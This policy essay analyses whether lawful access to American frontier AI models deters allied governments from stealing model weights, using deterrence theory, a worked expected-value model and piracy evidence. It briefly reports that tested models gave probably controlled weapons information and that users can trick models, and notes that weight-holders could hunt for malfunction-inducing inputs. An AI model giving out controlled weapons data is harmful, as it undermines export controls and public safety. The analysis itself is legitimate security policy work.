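# Whether access to American frontier AI models reduces allied governments' incentive to steal them

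## What allied governments can be given and what they could steal

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and American companies build most of the leading ones. Governments allied with the United States want to use these models for cyber defence and other purposes, but the companies that own them and the American government, which regulates those companies, decide who can. Deterrence by access is the idea that the United States can discourage its allies from stealing such models by lawfully giving them much of what they would gain from theft. An ally with good access has less reason to steal and could lose that access if caught.

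In early April 2026 the American developer Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. By May the Japanese government was negotiating for access, according to VOI's *Japan Seeks Access to Anthropic AI*, which draws on the Kyodo news agency. The government was also preparing for attackers with similar tools. *Japan issues cybersecurity measures in response to Mythos, frontier AI threats* (Sakamaki, 2026) describes a government package that urged infrastructure operators, agencies and software vendors to strengthen their defences with advanced AI. On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence*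 (2026) reported that these included the Japanese government and several Japanese financial institutions, and that the digital minister welcomed "the expanded access for like-minded nations".

Anthropic could have refused Japan, or offered less than Tokyo wanted. A government in that position can buy hosted access from another company, which means using a model that stays on the provider's computers. OpenAI had already signalled that it would supply Japan with a rival to Mythos. The government can also ask for licensed weights, a copy of the model to keep in its own facility under agreed conditions. It can train its own model, download one that a developer has published for anyone to run, or steal one.

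A model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its neural network, the layered program that turns a question into an answer. The developer finds them through training, which means running enormous numbers of examples through the network and adjusting the weights until the outputs improve. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the first and most computationally intensive stage of training at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the cost of developing a leading system at hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference, which is running the finished model to answer a question, can take far less hardware. Google Cloud runs one of its lighter Gemini models on a single server with eight chips, though serving a whole government with a larger model would take many more. This difference in cost makes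 weights worth stealing, because a thief with enough chips for inference can use the finished model without paying to train it.

### Forms of access

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, distinguish forms of access by which part of a model the developer shares, what the recipient may do with it, and which groups get that permission. The recipient might only sample the model's outputs, or might also inspect it, modify it or fine-tune it (train the finished model further on extra data). A government weighing an offer will want to know who can read its queries, who can alter the model and who can turn it off. The table lists forms of access from the one that gives the ally the least control to the one that gives it the most.

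| Form of access | Who can see the queries | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public product, such as a chat application | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Programming interface, through which the ally's own software sends requests | Provider | Provider; some let customers fine-tune | Provider |
| Early access for vetted users | Provider | Provider | Provider |
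| Dedicated instance in the ally's territory | Ally, if the queries stay on its network | Provider | Provider, through a connection that the model needs to run |
| Licensed weights in a secured facility | Ally | Ally, within the licence | Ally; the provider has a contractual claim |
| Joint development | Both, as they agree | Both | Neither alone, if each keeps a copy |

A public product, a programming interface and early access are all hosted access. (Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for use through an application.) The weights stay with the provider, which can monitor, limit or end the use. Monitoring is a serious concern for a cyber agency, because asking a model to find holes in the software that runs its country's power grid may give a foreign company a list of them. The provider is also subject to its own government's orders. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department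 ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including those in allied countries, from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Early access gives the ally a better model but hardly any more control over it. Anthropic made each new organisation meet its security requirements before getting access. OpenAI runs a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). Anthropic has since offered the newer Mythos 5.2 to vetted defenders in the US public sector, who can use it inside an Amazon cloud for American government work, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

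A dedicated instance puts the machines on the ally's soil. In the version that Google calls "connected", the customer buys an approved server and keeps its data on its own network, while Google supplies and manages the software, as Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* explains. The weights are then in the customer's building, but the customer cannot read them if the design works. Gemini runs inside confidential virtual machines, whose memory the server's owner cannot inspect. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* says these protect both the weights and the customer's prompts. The server must keep sending Google proof, over the internet, that it is running the approved software unaltered. If that signal fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns. Google Cloud describes this as a security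 check, but Google could presumably also use it to shut the model off by refusing to accept the signal.

Google's "air-gapped" product, which has no internet connection, is the closest thing on the market to licensed weights. Google Cloud (2025) announced that NATO's communications agency had bought it for classified work at a NATO analysis and training centre, and that the data would stay on NATO territory. According to Breaking Defense, the centre is in Bydgoszcz, Poland, and the product includes Gemini. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* reported that several Singapore government agencies were early adopters of on-premises Gemini.

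Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* illustrate what such a licence involves. The customer must let only a limited group of staff "copy, download, backup, write to, or modify" the models, which implies that some of its staff will be able to do so. It must guard the rooms and report any breach. It may fine-tune Google's models on its own data, and nobody else may use the result without its permission. It may not extract a model's components or use the outputs to build similar models, and a government customer must delete everything when its order ends. Google may suspend the use of its models if the customer breaks the security rules, but the terms describe no way to do this from outside, and there is no obvious way to do it on a disconnected machine. Revocability, the supplier's ability to end access after granting it, therefore depends on the ally keeping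 its promise. An ally that kept running the model after its licence ended would be in breach of contract, but nothing in the terms suggests that the model would stop working.

Joint development would give an ally more than a licence for finished weights would. An ally that put staff, money or chips into training a model alongside an American developer would learn how to make the next one.

The arrangements that give an ally the most control have not included the best models. Mythos reached Japan as a service under Anthropic's control. Google offers less capable models for a customer's own server room. Its documentation for the connected version lists only Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) announced newer models for both versions from the same Flash line, which is Google's faster and cheaper one. Google did plan to put the stronger Gemini 2.5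 Pro on customers' premises in 2025, when, according to TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Anthropic and OpenAI did not support on-premises use of their latest models. An ally that wants both the best model and full control over it may therefore find no seller, but stolen weights would provide both.

### What a thief could take

Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that the thief can then run the model without restrictions, modify it, or study it to build a competitor. The owner cannot recall the copy. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is weak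 evidence that allies have not stolen weights, since a competent intelligence service leaves few traces and a victim may prefer to keep quiet.

Training methods are harder to steal all at once than a model is, because they exist partly in code and partly in the knowledge of the people who wrote it. They are most useful to a government that already has capable developers and plenty of chips. Such a government might gain more from stealing methods than from stealing a model, since a method can remain useful after any single model is outdated.

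Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, requires use of the stronger model but not its weights, so an ordinary paying customer can attempt it. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. Because distillation needs an existing stronger model, it cannot by itself push past the frontier. Developers routinely distil their own models, and the practice is theft only when it is done to someone else's model against the terms of use, which is what American developers accuse Chinese rivals of.

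A government can also use a hosted service without authorization, through a front company or someone else's login. Just Security notes that users can falsify their location and hide their identity. The government doesn't get a copy of the model this way, and the provider can close the account once it notices. But this access may be enough for a single job, such as finding the vulnerabilities in one piece of software.

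Stealing a model would be technology theft, which is different from political spying. Friendly governments have long spied on each other to learn how the other will vote, what it will concede in a negotiation, and whether it will honour a commitment. The 2013 reports that American intelligence had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone concerned this kind of spying. An ally learns very little about Washington's intentions from using a frontier model, however generous the terms, so access leaves the motive for political spying roughly unchanged. Much of the evidence that allies spy on each other is evidence of political spying. It shows that they have the skill and will risk a row, but not whether they would steal a product that they could buy.

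A 2024 article on American AI exports from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, set out the case against building data centres in the Gulf, where a host state could more easily steal weights, training data and algorithmic insights. It cited the Saudi agents who infiltrated Twitter in 2014–2015 and stole sensitive information. Those agents were after the personal details of the kingdom's critics and had no evident interest in Twitter's technology. An insider on a foreign payroll could also copy weights, so the Twitter infiltration is relevant to how a state might steal a model, but it is much weaker evidence that a state would want to.

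### Which governments count as allies

An allied government is one with a defence treaty or a long-standing security partnership with the United States. This includes the NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, as well as partners without a mutual defence treaty, such as Israel and Gulf states like Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Carnegie Endowment described a camp in Washington that would restrict the most advanced AI technology to the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and a few others, probably including Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. This would exclude Türkiye, a NATO member, along with India and the Gulf states. Companies also make their own decisions about which countries get access. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* listed India beside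 Canada, France, Germany and Japan among the countries that gained access in June.

Allies have more lawful alternatives to theft than China or Russia. Some are trying to build their own AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a report by the London defence think tank RUSI, says that a British coalition including BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" and that the European Commission has proposed measures to expand Europe's own AI infrastructure. RUSI doubts that such efforts will bring real independence. Allies can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download immediately and no supplier can revoke. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight ones. The gap may matter more for cyber defence than that estimate suggests, because RUSI found that closed models were still better at the deepest reasoning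 about how to exploit a flaw. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so a Japanese or Polish agency may not want one near its classified networks.

An ally can also wait for other developers to catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many of them to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Waiting does little to protect a government against flaws that attackers can find today. Still, each lawful route to a model reduces what an ally would gain by stealing one. An ally caught stealing would also risk losing American intelligence sharing, arms supplies and perhaps a defence guarantee, none of which China or Russia receives from the United States.

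## How access changes the decision to steal

An ally with good lawful access to American models could still decide to steal one. The case for deterrence by access is strongest when four premises hold:

1. Access replaces much of what stolen weights would give the ally.
2. The ally expects its access to last.
3. Exposure would cost the ally dearly, and losing access would add to that cost.
4. Access does not make theft much easier.

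Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold. A cyber agency might do nearly all its work on a hosted model and still want its own copy in case Washington cuts off access. It might value its access highly but expect to get away with stealing the model. Access might also make theft easier, if the ally's engineers learn how to copy a model by running it on their own premises.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) offers some evidence of what access is worth without the weights. It examines Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared its Mythos model, and compares large American firms that had the model with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. Within six months, the firms with access more than doubled the number of software flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and the increase was largest for high-impact flaws. So hosted access can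 be very valuable for cyber defence. But we can't tell from this comparison how much more the firms would have found with their own copy of the model, which is the difference that matters to a potential thief.

### Punishment, denial, entanglement and norms

In a 2017 article in *International Security*, the political scientist Joseph Nye defines deterrence as making someone believe that they would lose more from an action than they can expect to gain. He describes four means of dissuasion in cyberspace. Punishment is retaliation after an attack. Denial is defence good enough to make an attack fail or take too much effort. Entanglement is a relationship in which a successful attack hurts the attacker as well as the victim. Norms dissuade because an attack that breaks them damages the attacker's reputation. Nye notes that purists would count only punishment, or punishment and denial, as deterrence,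 but he thinks this is mostly a disagreement about terminology.

The United States could more plausibly punish an ally for stealing a model by ending its access to one than by imposing sanctions, because losing access is a smaller penalty. Punishment is the usual proposal for protecting AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, recommends that the United States commit in advance to responses such as economic sanctions if a state steals weights. This recommendation is aimed at adversaries. Washington would probably hesitate to sanction a government whose bases and intelligence it uses, so an ally may not find the threat very believable.

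Access could be described as a form of entanglement. According to Nye, a government may choose not to attack an undefended target, even without fear of retaliation, because it would lose the benefits of the existing relationship. In 2009, for example, the Chinese army urged its government to sell some of its dollar holdings to punish the United States for arming Taiwan. China's central bank pointed out that this would impose large costs on China, and the government sided with the bank.

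But selling the dollars would have hurt China whether or not Washington responded. Secretly copying a model's weights usually hurts the ally only if someone finds out and responds, though the copy might also, for example, leak from the ally's servers to a common enemy. Losing access is therefore closer to punishment, whose main weakness in cyberspace is that the victim must first work out who did it. Nye says that attribution matters little for entanglement, so using his term here would make deterrence by access sound more robust than it is. He also notes that an attacker can never be sure how good the victim's investigators are. An ally might therefore hold back because it overestimates them.

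Denial, or defending against theft, affects whether access makes theft easier. Nye expects at least some operations by the military or intelligence agencies of major powers to get through most defences, and several American allies have very capable agencies. Good security can still make theft slower and riskier for them.

Norms offer less protection. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property for economic advantage. The United States had long distinguished such theft from spying for political or military purposes, which it openly does. An ally that stole a model to defend its power grid could say it acted for national security, and the United States would find that hard to answer because it draws the same distinction.

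The simplest effect of access is that the ally needs the weights less, and none of the four means covers this. But Nye quotes an older, broader definition from the Cold War theorist Glenn Snyder, in which deterrence can work through the promise of reward as well as the threat of sanctions.

### Crime and lawful income

An economic theory of crime includes both effects. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than what they could get by using their time and other resources elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. Crime should therefore fall when lawful work pays more. Becker also notes that the same prison sentence generally costs more to someone who could earn more outside.

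Hosted access is like lawful income in both respects. It gives the ally a better alternative to theft, and the allies that benefit most from it would lose the most if cut off. But a job takes up time that a burglar could spend stealing, whereas a government can use a hosted model while trying to steal its weights. It would lose access only if someone exposed it. Access therefore reduces the gain from a successful, secret theft only to the extent that the weights would provide what the ally already has.

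Becker also notes that a fine costs society almost nothing overall, because others receive what the offender pays, while imprisonment costs money and benefits few people directly. Cutting off an ally's access is more like imprisonment, because the American developer loses a customer and the ally's networks, some of which American forces may depend on, become easier to attack.

### A model of the decision

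A short calculation shows how the premises fit together. It uses the following quantities:

- W is the value to the ally of having the weights alone.
- A is the value of having access alone.
- B is the value of having both.
- p is the probability that the theft succeeds.
- d is the probability that someone exposes it.
- C is the cost of the operation.
- L is everything else the ally loses if exposed, such as intelligence sharing or arms supplies.

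This analysis assumes that a successful theft is as likely to be exposed as a failed one. It also assumes that exposure always ends the ally's access, that an exposed ally keeps any weights it has copied, and that the ally cares only about the average result, not about risk itself.

For an ally without access, the net gain from attempting theft is:

pW − C − dL

An attempted theft by an ally with access has four possible outcomes. The last column uses illustrative values of W = 100, A = 70, B = 120, p = 0.3 and d = 0.5.

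| Outcome of the attempt | Probability | What the ally then has | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds and stays secret | p(1 − d) | Weights and access, B | 0.15 × 120 = 18 |
| Succeeds but comes to light | pd | Weights only, W | 0.15 × 100 = 15 |
| Fails and stays secret | (1 − p)(1 − d) | Access only, A | 0.35 × 70 = 24.5 |
| Fails and comes to light | (1 − p)d | Neither | 0 |

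The ally must also pay for the operation and risk its other losses. And since it could have kept its access by doing nothing, A has to come off the total. The net gain is:

p(1 − d)B + pdW + (1 − p)(1 − d)A − C − dL − A

Let C = 5 and L = 40. Without access, theft brings in 30 on average and loses 25, for a net gain of 5. With access, the four outcomes average 57.5, and subtracting the same 25 leaves 32.5. The ally would have had 70 by not stealing, so stealing leaves it 37.5 worse off.

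The units are arbitrary and the values are guesses, since Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed weight theft from which to estimate them. Still, it is reasonable to start from a case where the thief benefits. In *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage* (1999), Whitney and Gaisford built an earlier formal model and found that the spying country typically gains, even though its targets often run counter-espionage operations. ITIF, an American technology think tank, summarises a 2020 study in *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022). The study found that industrial espionage had narrowed East Germany's technological gap with the West. East Germany was an adversary with no alliance to lose, so its case supports a high value for W but is weak evidence of what an ally would do.

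Access can reduce an ally's incentive to steal in two ways: it already supplies part of what the weights would (substitution), and the ally could lose it if the theft were exposed (forfeiture). To separate these effects, suppose the ally would keep access even if the theft were exposed. The ally would then lose 10 points by stealing instead of 37.5. Substitution therefore accounts for 15 points of the total change of 42.5, and forfeiture for the other 27.5.

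The 15 points come from the overlap between access and weights. Access alone is worth 70 points and the weights alone are worth 100, but together they are worth only 120, so 50 points are duplicated. The ally has a 30% chance of obtaining those 50 points a second time, and 30% of 50 is 15.

An ally caught stealing the weights loses all 70 points of its access if the theft failed, but only 20 if it succeeded, because it can fall back on its stolen copy. The threat of a cut-off is therefore weakest against a government that is confident of succeeding. The calculation probably understates what a successful thief loses, because it treats the model as fixed. A stolen copy goes out of date, while an ally in good standing might expect access to later models.

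Forfeiture can also work without any substitution. If weights and access did completely different things, B would be 170. Theft would still lose 30, because the ally would be risking access worth 70 for a 30% chance of success. Hosted access can therefore deter theft even if it is a poor replacement for weights, as long as it is worth keeping and the ally expects to lose it by stealing.

If the ally would lose nothing from exposure, so that L is zero and access continues, it gains 10 from theft despite having access. The result is the same if the ally is certain that it won't be caught. Without access it would gain 25, so access reduces the incentive to steal, but not enough to deter theft.

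Detection is especially important when an ally has access, because exposure also triggers the loss of that access. In Becker's framework, a risk-neutral offender responds equally to the same percentage increase in the odds of conviction or in the punishment. But for an ally with access, raising the odds of exposure by a fifth reduces the value of theft by 9.5 points, while raising L by a fifth reduces it by only 4.

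### Two ways for access to fail

Access could make theft easier. Suppose it raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.6 and lowers the chance of exposure from 0.5 to 0.2. The government then gains 9 from theft, more than it would without any access. Neither change alone would make theft worthwhile, since the government would lose 15 if only the chance of success changed and 9 if only the chance of exposure did.

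Few forms of access are likely to help a thief in both ways. Using a chat application brings someone hardly any closer to obtaining the weights. Licensing the weights to an ally is a more serious concern, because some of the ally's staff may be able to copy the files.

Access could also fail to deter theft if the ally fears that the United States will end that access for reasons unrelated to theft. Whether this fear matters depends on how much the ally wants the weights. Let q be the probability the ally assigns to its access lasting if nobody catches it stealing. For simplicity, assume that access is worth nothing unless it lasts. With the original values, access deters theft as long as q is above about 12%.

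If the weights are worth 200 and having both the weights and access is worth 220, an ally without access gains 35 by stealing, while one whose access is certain to last loses 7.5. If q is the probability that access lasts, theft is worthwhile when 35(1 − q) > 7.5q, so access deters it only if the ally thinks access is at least 82% likely to last. If the weights are worth more than 225 and access still adds 20 to them, theft is worthwhile even when access is completely reliable.

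An ally that only wants help with software flaws may be closer to the first case. An ally that believes it needs a frontier model to survive a war may be closer to the second and would need far more reassurance.

Recent events make 82% look hard to reach. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on controls over frontier AI, says that the order of June 2026 punished allies "indiscriminately". The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that access to Mythos 5 returned on 30 June, but only for pre-approved American government organisations and participants in Glasswing. Before the order, The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* warned that countries like Australia could not assume they would always have such models. This is one commentator's view, and we can't infer from it what probability the Australian government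 would give. But a close ally that took the warning seriously would have trouble putting q above 80%.

A threat to punish theft gives an ally a reason not to steal only if the ally believes that restraint will spare it. The political scientist Reid Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe and believable coercive threats can fail when the target doubts that compliance will spare it. In the conclusion to his book on the subject, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, he adds that what a government does to strengthen its threats can weaken its assurances, a problem he calls the assurance dilemma.

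An American company can end hosted access within minutes, so an ally has good reason to believe that it could lose access for stealing. But the company could also end access during a trade dispute or a security scare, which makes hosted access harder to rely on. An ally that licenses the weights can rely on the copy in its own building, but it has less reason to fear that the supplier could take that copy back.

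A supplier could try to keep the threat of cutting off an ally that steals, while making its promise of access more credible, by making unjustified withdrawal harmful to itself. In *Cut Off*, the policy writer Anton Leicht proposes that allies offer American companies cheap energy or other favourable terms for data centres in return for guaranteed access. Companies that broke the guarantee would be left with data centres that had no power, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against any attempt by Washington to force them to break it. To deter theft, the guarantee would need an exception for it, or the ally could steal and keep its access.

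### What the model leaves out

The calculation treats an ally as a single decision-maker. Nye warns against this, noting that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry may see the same risk very differently. Within an allied government, the intelligence agency would get the weights and the credit for obtaining them, while losing access might hurt hospitals, banks and other ministries. An agency that ignored all the consequences of exposure would see a gain of 10 from theft, even though its country could expect to lose 37.5. Access is more likely to deter theft if the head of government has to approve the operation, or if the agency itself depends on the hosted model for its daily work.

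Individual spies have motives of their own. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* finds that most of the spies who passed American atomic secrets to the Soviet Union acted out of ideology. An employee of an AI company might similarly offer the weights to a foreign government. This would make the operation cheaper and more likely to succeed, so the government might accept an offer it would never have sought.

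The model also leaves out prestige. Some governments may want a frontier model partly for the status of having one, which a subscription to an American service does not provide. But an ally could hardly boast about a stolen model, so prestige is a better reason to build one than to steal one.

The most important option missing from a choice between access and theft is building a model. An ally that doubts its access can fund its own developers, or buy from another country, without risking the alliance. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that sudden restrictions push users towards rival suppliers, and it does not present theft as the likely response. Even generous access may not prevent allies from building or buying elsewhere. Some proposals would have the United States share AI benefits in exchange for commitments from other countries, but *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit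 Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) cautions that powerful states could use such sharing for coercion. A government worried about coercion might build its own model precisely because American access has become so valuable to it.

The evidence is harder to interpret when an ally can build its own models. If an ally has access and does not steal, access may have deterred it, or it may have preferred to build all along. Building may not remove the temptation to steal, either. A government with its own developers and chips can learn more from stolen weights than one without them, so W may rise as a national programme grows.

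A reader commenting on *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* objected more broadly that a game-theoretic model may fail completely if it omits even one move that a real government could make. That is a good reason not to treat 82% as a forecast. The arithmetic still helps identify which assumptions matter. For example, it shows that access can deter theft even if it is a poor substitute for weights, which is not obvious from the verbal argument.

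### A test with television viewers

Nobody has measured how access affects theft by governments, but researchers have measured how it affects piracy by consumers. On 1 December 2007, after a pricing dispute between Apple and the American television network NBC, NBC's programmes disappeared from the iTunes store. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, used the removal to test whether people pirate more when they can no longer buy. They counted illegal downloads of older NBC episodes through a popular file-sharing site for two weeks before and after the removal, and compared them with downloads of older episodes from ABC, CBS and Fox, whose programmes stayed on iTunes.

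Piracy of NBC's programmes rose by 11.4% more than piracy of the other networks' programmes (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 19.4%), or about 48,000 extra downloads a day. The researchers found no such increase in the same weeks of 2008, when nothing had changed on iTunes, so the time of year is unlikely to explain it. Sales of NBC's DVDs on Amazon did not detectably change. Viewers who lost one lawful source apparently preferred an illegal download to a lawful product in a less convenient form. An allied government that lost access to a model might likewise find that an older or weaker one, though lawful, is no replacement.

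The extra piracy was about twice as large as NBC's previous iTunes sales of some 23,000 episodes a day, though the estimate is imprecise, and Danaher and colleagues could not rule out that the increase was smaller than the lost sales. They suggest that a viewer has to learn how to use the software, or get over some moral discomfort, before pirating for the first time, but that each further download is easy. Espionage also takes initial effort. Once an agency has recruited an insider or broken into a developer's network, a second theft may be much easier than the first. If so, even a short interruption in access could do lasting damage, because an ally that built up this capability during the interruption would still have it afterwards.

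The study provides only weak support for that worry. When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its programmes fell by 7.7% relative to the other networks, less than it had risen. But the new television season was starting then, and the data were noisy. The result is compatible with no fall at all or with a fall large enough to cancel the earlier rise.

The comparison with governments is limited in other ways. Viewers ran little risk of punishment, and those caught pirating an episode would presumably have kept their iTunes accounts. The study therefore measures substitution but not the deterrent effect of forfeiture, which accounted for most of the deterrence in the worked example. A pirated episode is also nearly identical to a purchased one, whereas weights let a government do things that hosted access does not. Finally, the 11.4% is an average over a very large number of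 downloads, but the United States has only a few dozen allies, and any one of them could steal a developer's weights.

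## What stolen weights offer that hosted access does not

The first premise of deterrence by access is that lawful access replaces much of what stolen weights would give an ally. Whether it does depends on who in the government uses the model. A ministry that drafts letters and writes software loses very little by relying on an American company's computers, but an intelligence agency may be unable to use the same service for its most important work.

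### What the weights would add

The most obvious advantage is secrecy, because a government that runs a model on its own machines can ask questions that nobody else sees. Denmark's intelligence services, for example, might want help analysing American intentions towards Greenland, which President Trump has said the United States should own, but they could hardly use an American company's servers for that. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues warn in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that states with frontier AI could copy the sensitive data that other countries send to their models. The provider might also learn which software flaws an ally had found. That would be worse for the ally's hackers than for its cyber agency, because the hackers want the flaws to stay unfixed. Leicht suspects that America's National Security Agency would like to know which flaws a new model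 can find before anyone patches them.

Weights also free the user from the provider's refusals and usage rules. Suppose Polish engineers ask a hosted model for help with a missile's guidance system. Just Security argues that if the model gives them controlled technical data, American law probably treats the developer as the exporter and may hold it liable even if the users tricked the model. So the developer has reason to make the model refuse. But refusals are a fairly weak reason to steal weights. The Law Reform Institute put straightforward questions about weapons to models from four leading American developers, and every model gave information that was probably controlled in at least one category. A provider can also relax its refusals for a government it has vetted.

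Fine-tuning a model on classified data is harder with hosted access than with the weights, because a customer normally has to send the provider its training data. A navy would not send out its classified reports on Russian submarines. If it held the weights, it could train the model on those reports on a network with no outside connection.

A stolen copy would keep working if an enemy cut the undersea cables that link an ally to American data centres during a war. It would also keep working if the ally lost hosted access in a dispute with Washington, which the June 2026 order showed to be a real possibility. Hosted access also comes with the provider's terms, which might rule out the use the government has in mind. Abecassis and colleagues note that even the licence for Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download, prohibits most military applications.

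A stolen copy would also stay the same. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) points out that a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once delivered, whereas the provider of a hosted model can keep changing how the model behaves. An air force might spend months testing a hosted model for mission planning, then find that the version it tested no longer existed.

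Finally, engineers who hold the weights can trace the calculations behind an answer and look for hidden behaviour before installing the model in a command centre. They can also search much more efficiently for inputs that make the model malfunction. Those inputs would be useful against anyone else who runs the same model, including the American armed forces.

### Who would want them

A tax office that uses a model to answer letters would gain little from stolen weights. It can protect taxpayers' data by contract, and it needs a supplier to call when something breaks. A bank or software company is in much the same position, and it also could not openly sell a product built on a stolen model. An intelligence agency has nearly the opposite priorities. It already runs its own secure networks, it cannot tell outsiders what it is working on, and it has to plan for a possible breakdown in relations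 with Washington.

A national cyber agency falls between the two. Hosted access gives it most of what it needs to find flaws in widely used civilian software, as the results of Project Glasswing suggest, but the agency could not send a hosted model the source code of a classified weapons system.

So a government's ministries can be satisfied with hosted access while its intelligence agency is still tempted to steal the weights. Giving the ministries more hosted access does very little to reduce what the agency would gain from the weights, though it does give the country more to lose.

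### What theft does not deliver

A government that steals a model still needs chips and electricity to run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best model able to run on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a general index of AI capability, so a frontier model probably needs several servers. Most allied intelligence agencies could find those, but running the model for a whole country would be much harder. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that American AI computing capacity in October 2025 was equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 79,000 for the other G7 countries combined.

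Customers with hosted access pay for the use of the provider's chips as well as the model, but a thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. This matters a great deal for work such as searching a country's software for flaws, where a government might want thousands of copies running at once. Even the developers run short of computing capacity. Leicht describes Anthropic looking for spare capacity in other companies' data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI.

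The weights also come without the software needed to use them. The thief needs a program that runs the network efficiently across many chips, and tools that let the model read files or test code. It would have to write any of these it had not also stolen. Experience with open-weight models suggests that this is a serious obstacle even for people who have the developer's documentation. In a survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, the share of developers who got open models into production was 12 percentage points lower than for closed ones. Of 1,411 respondents, 27% named computing costs as a challenge, 24% maintenance and updates, 23% the complexity of deployment, and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models were not good enough. A thief would have all these problems and could not ask the developer for help. It would also have to hide the project from most of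 its own engineers.

### How fast a stolen copy loses value

How quickly a stolen copy goes out of date depends on how fast newer models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026) that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

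If a model has horizon H when a government steals it, and the frontier keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the best models t months later will have a horizon of:

H × 2^(t/3.6)

After six months, the latest hosted models could handle tasks about three times as long as the stolen copy could, and after a year about ten times as long. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's time-horizon data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time either way would put the one-year ratio between about 8 and 13. The horizons are less certain, and could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 if the estimates of human working time are systematically off. But an error that affects all models by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged.

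The pace may also increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes another METR report, which estimated that Anthropic's capabilities have recently advanced at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research.

A stolen model keeps the abilities it had when it was taken, and a newer model with a horizon ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as valuable. An agency that wants to translate intercepted phone calls could use the stolen copy for years. The copy loses value fastest when it is used against opponents who have newer models, such as to find flaws in software that the defenders have already checked with one.

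Allies can legally download open-weight models, which offer nearly everything that stolen weights add to hosted access, including secret queries, fine-tuning on classified data and immunity from cut-off. Once an open-weight model is as good as the stolen one, the theft no longer gives the ally much that it could not have downloaded.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's delay by finding the first day on which a public proprietary model had reached its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. An ally that refuses to put Chinese models on its secret networks therefore waits about six months, rather than three, for a lawful substitute. Mozilla, using METR's data, estimated the delay at 4.4 months. *Open-weight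 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, puts the delay for cyber work higher, at six to seven months.

Getting a stolen model running also takes time. If a government copied a cyber model on the day of its release and needed two months to get it running, it would have four or five months before an open-weight model caught up. It would have longer if it stole the model before release. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, the ones an intelligence service would most want.

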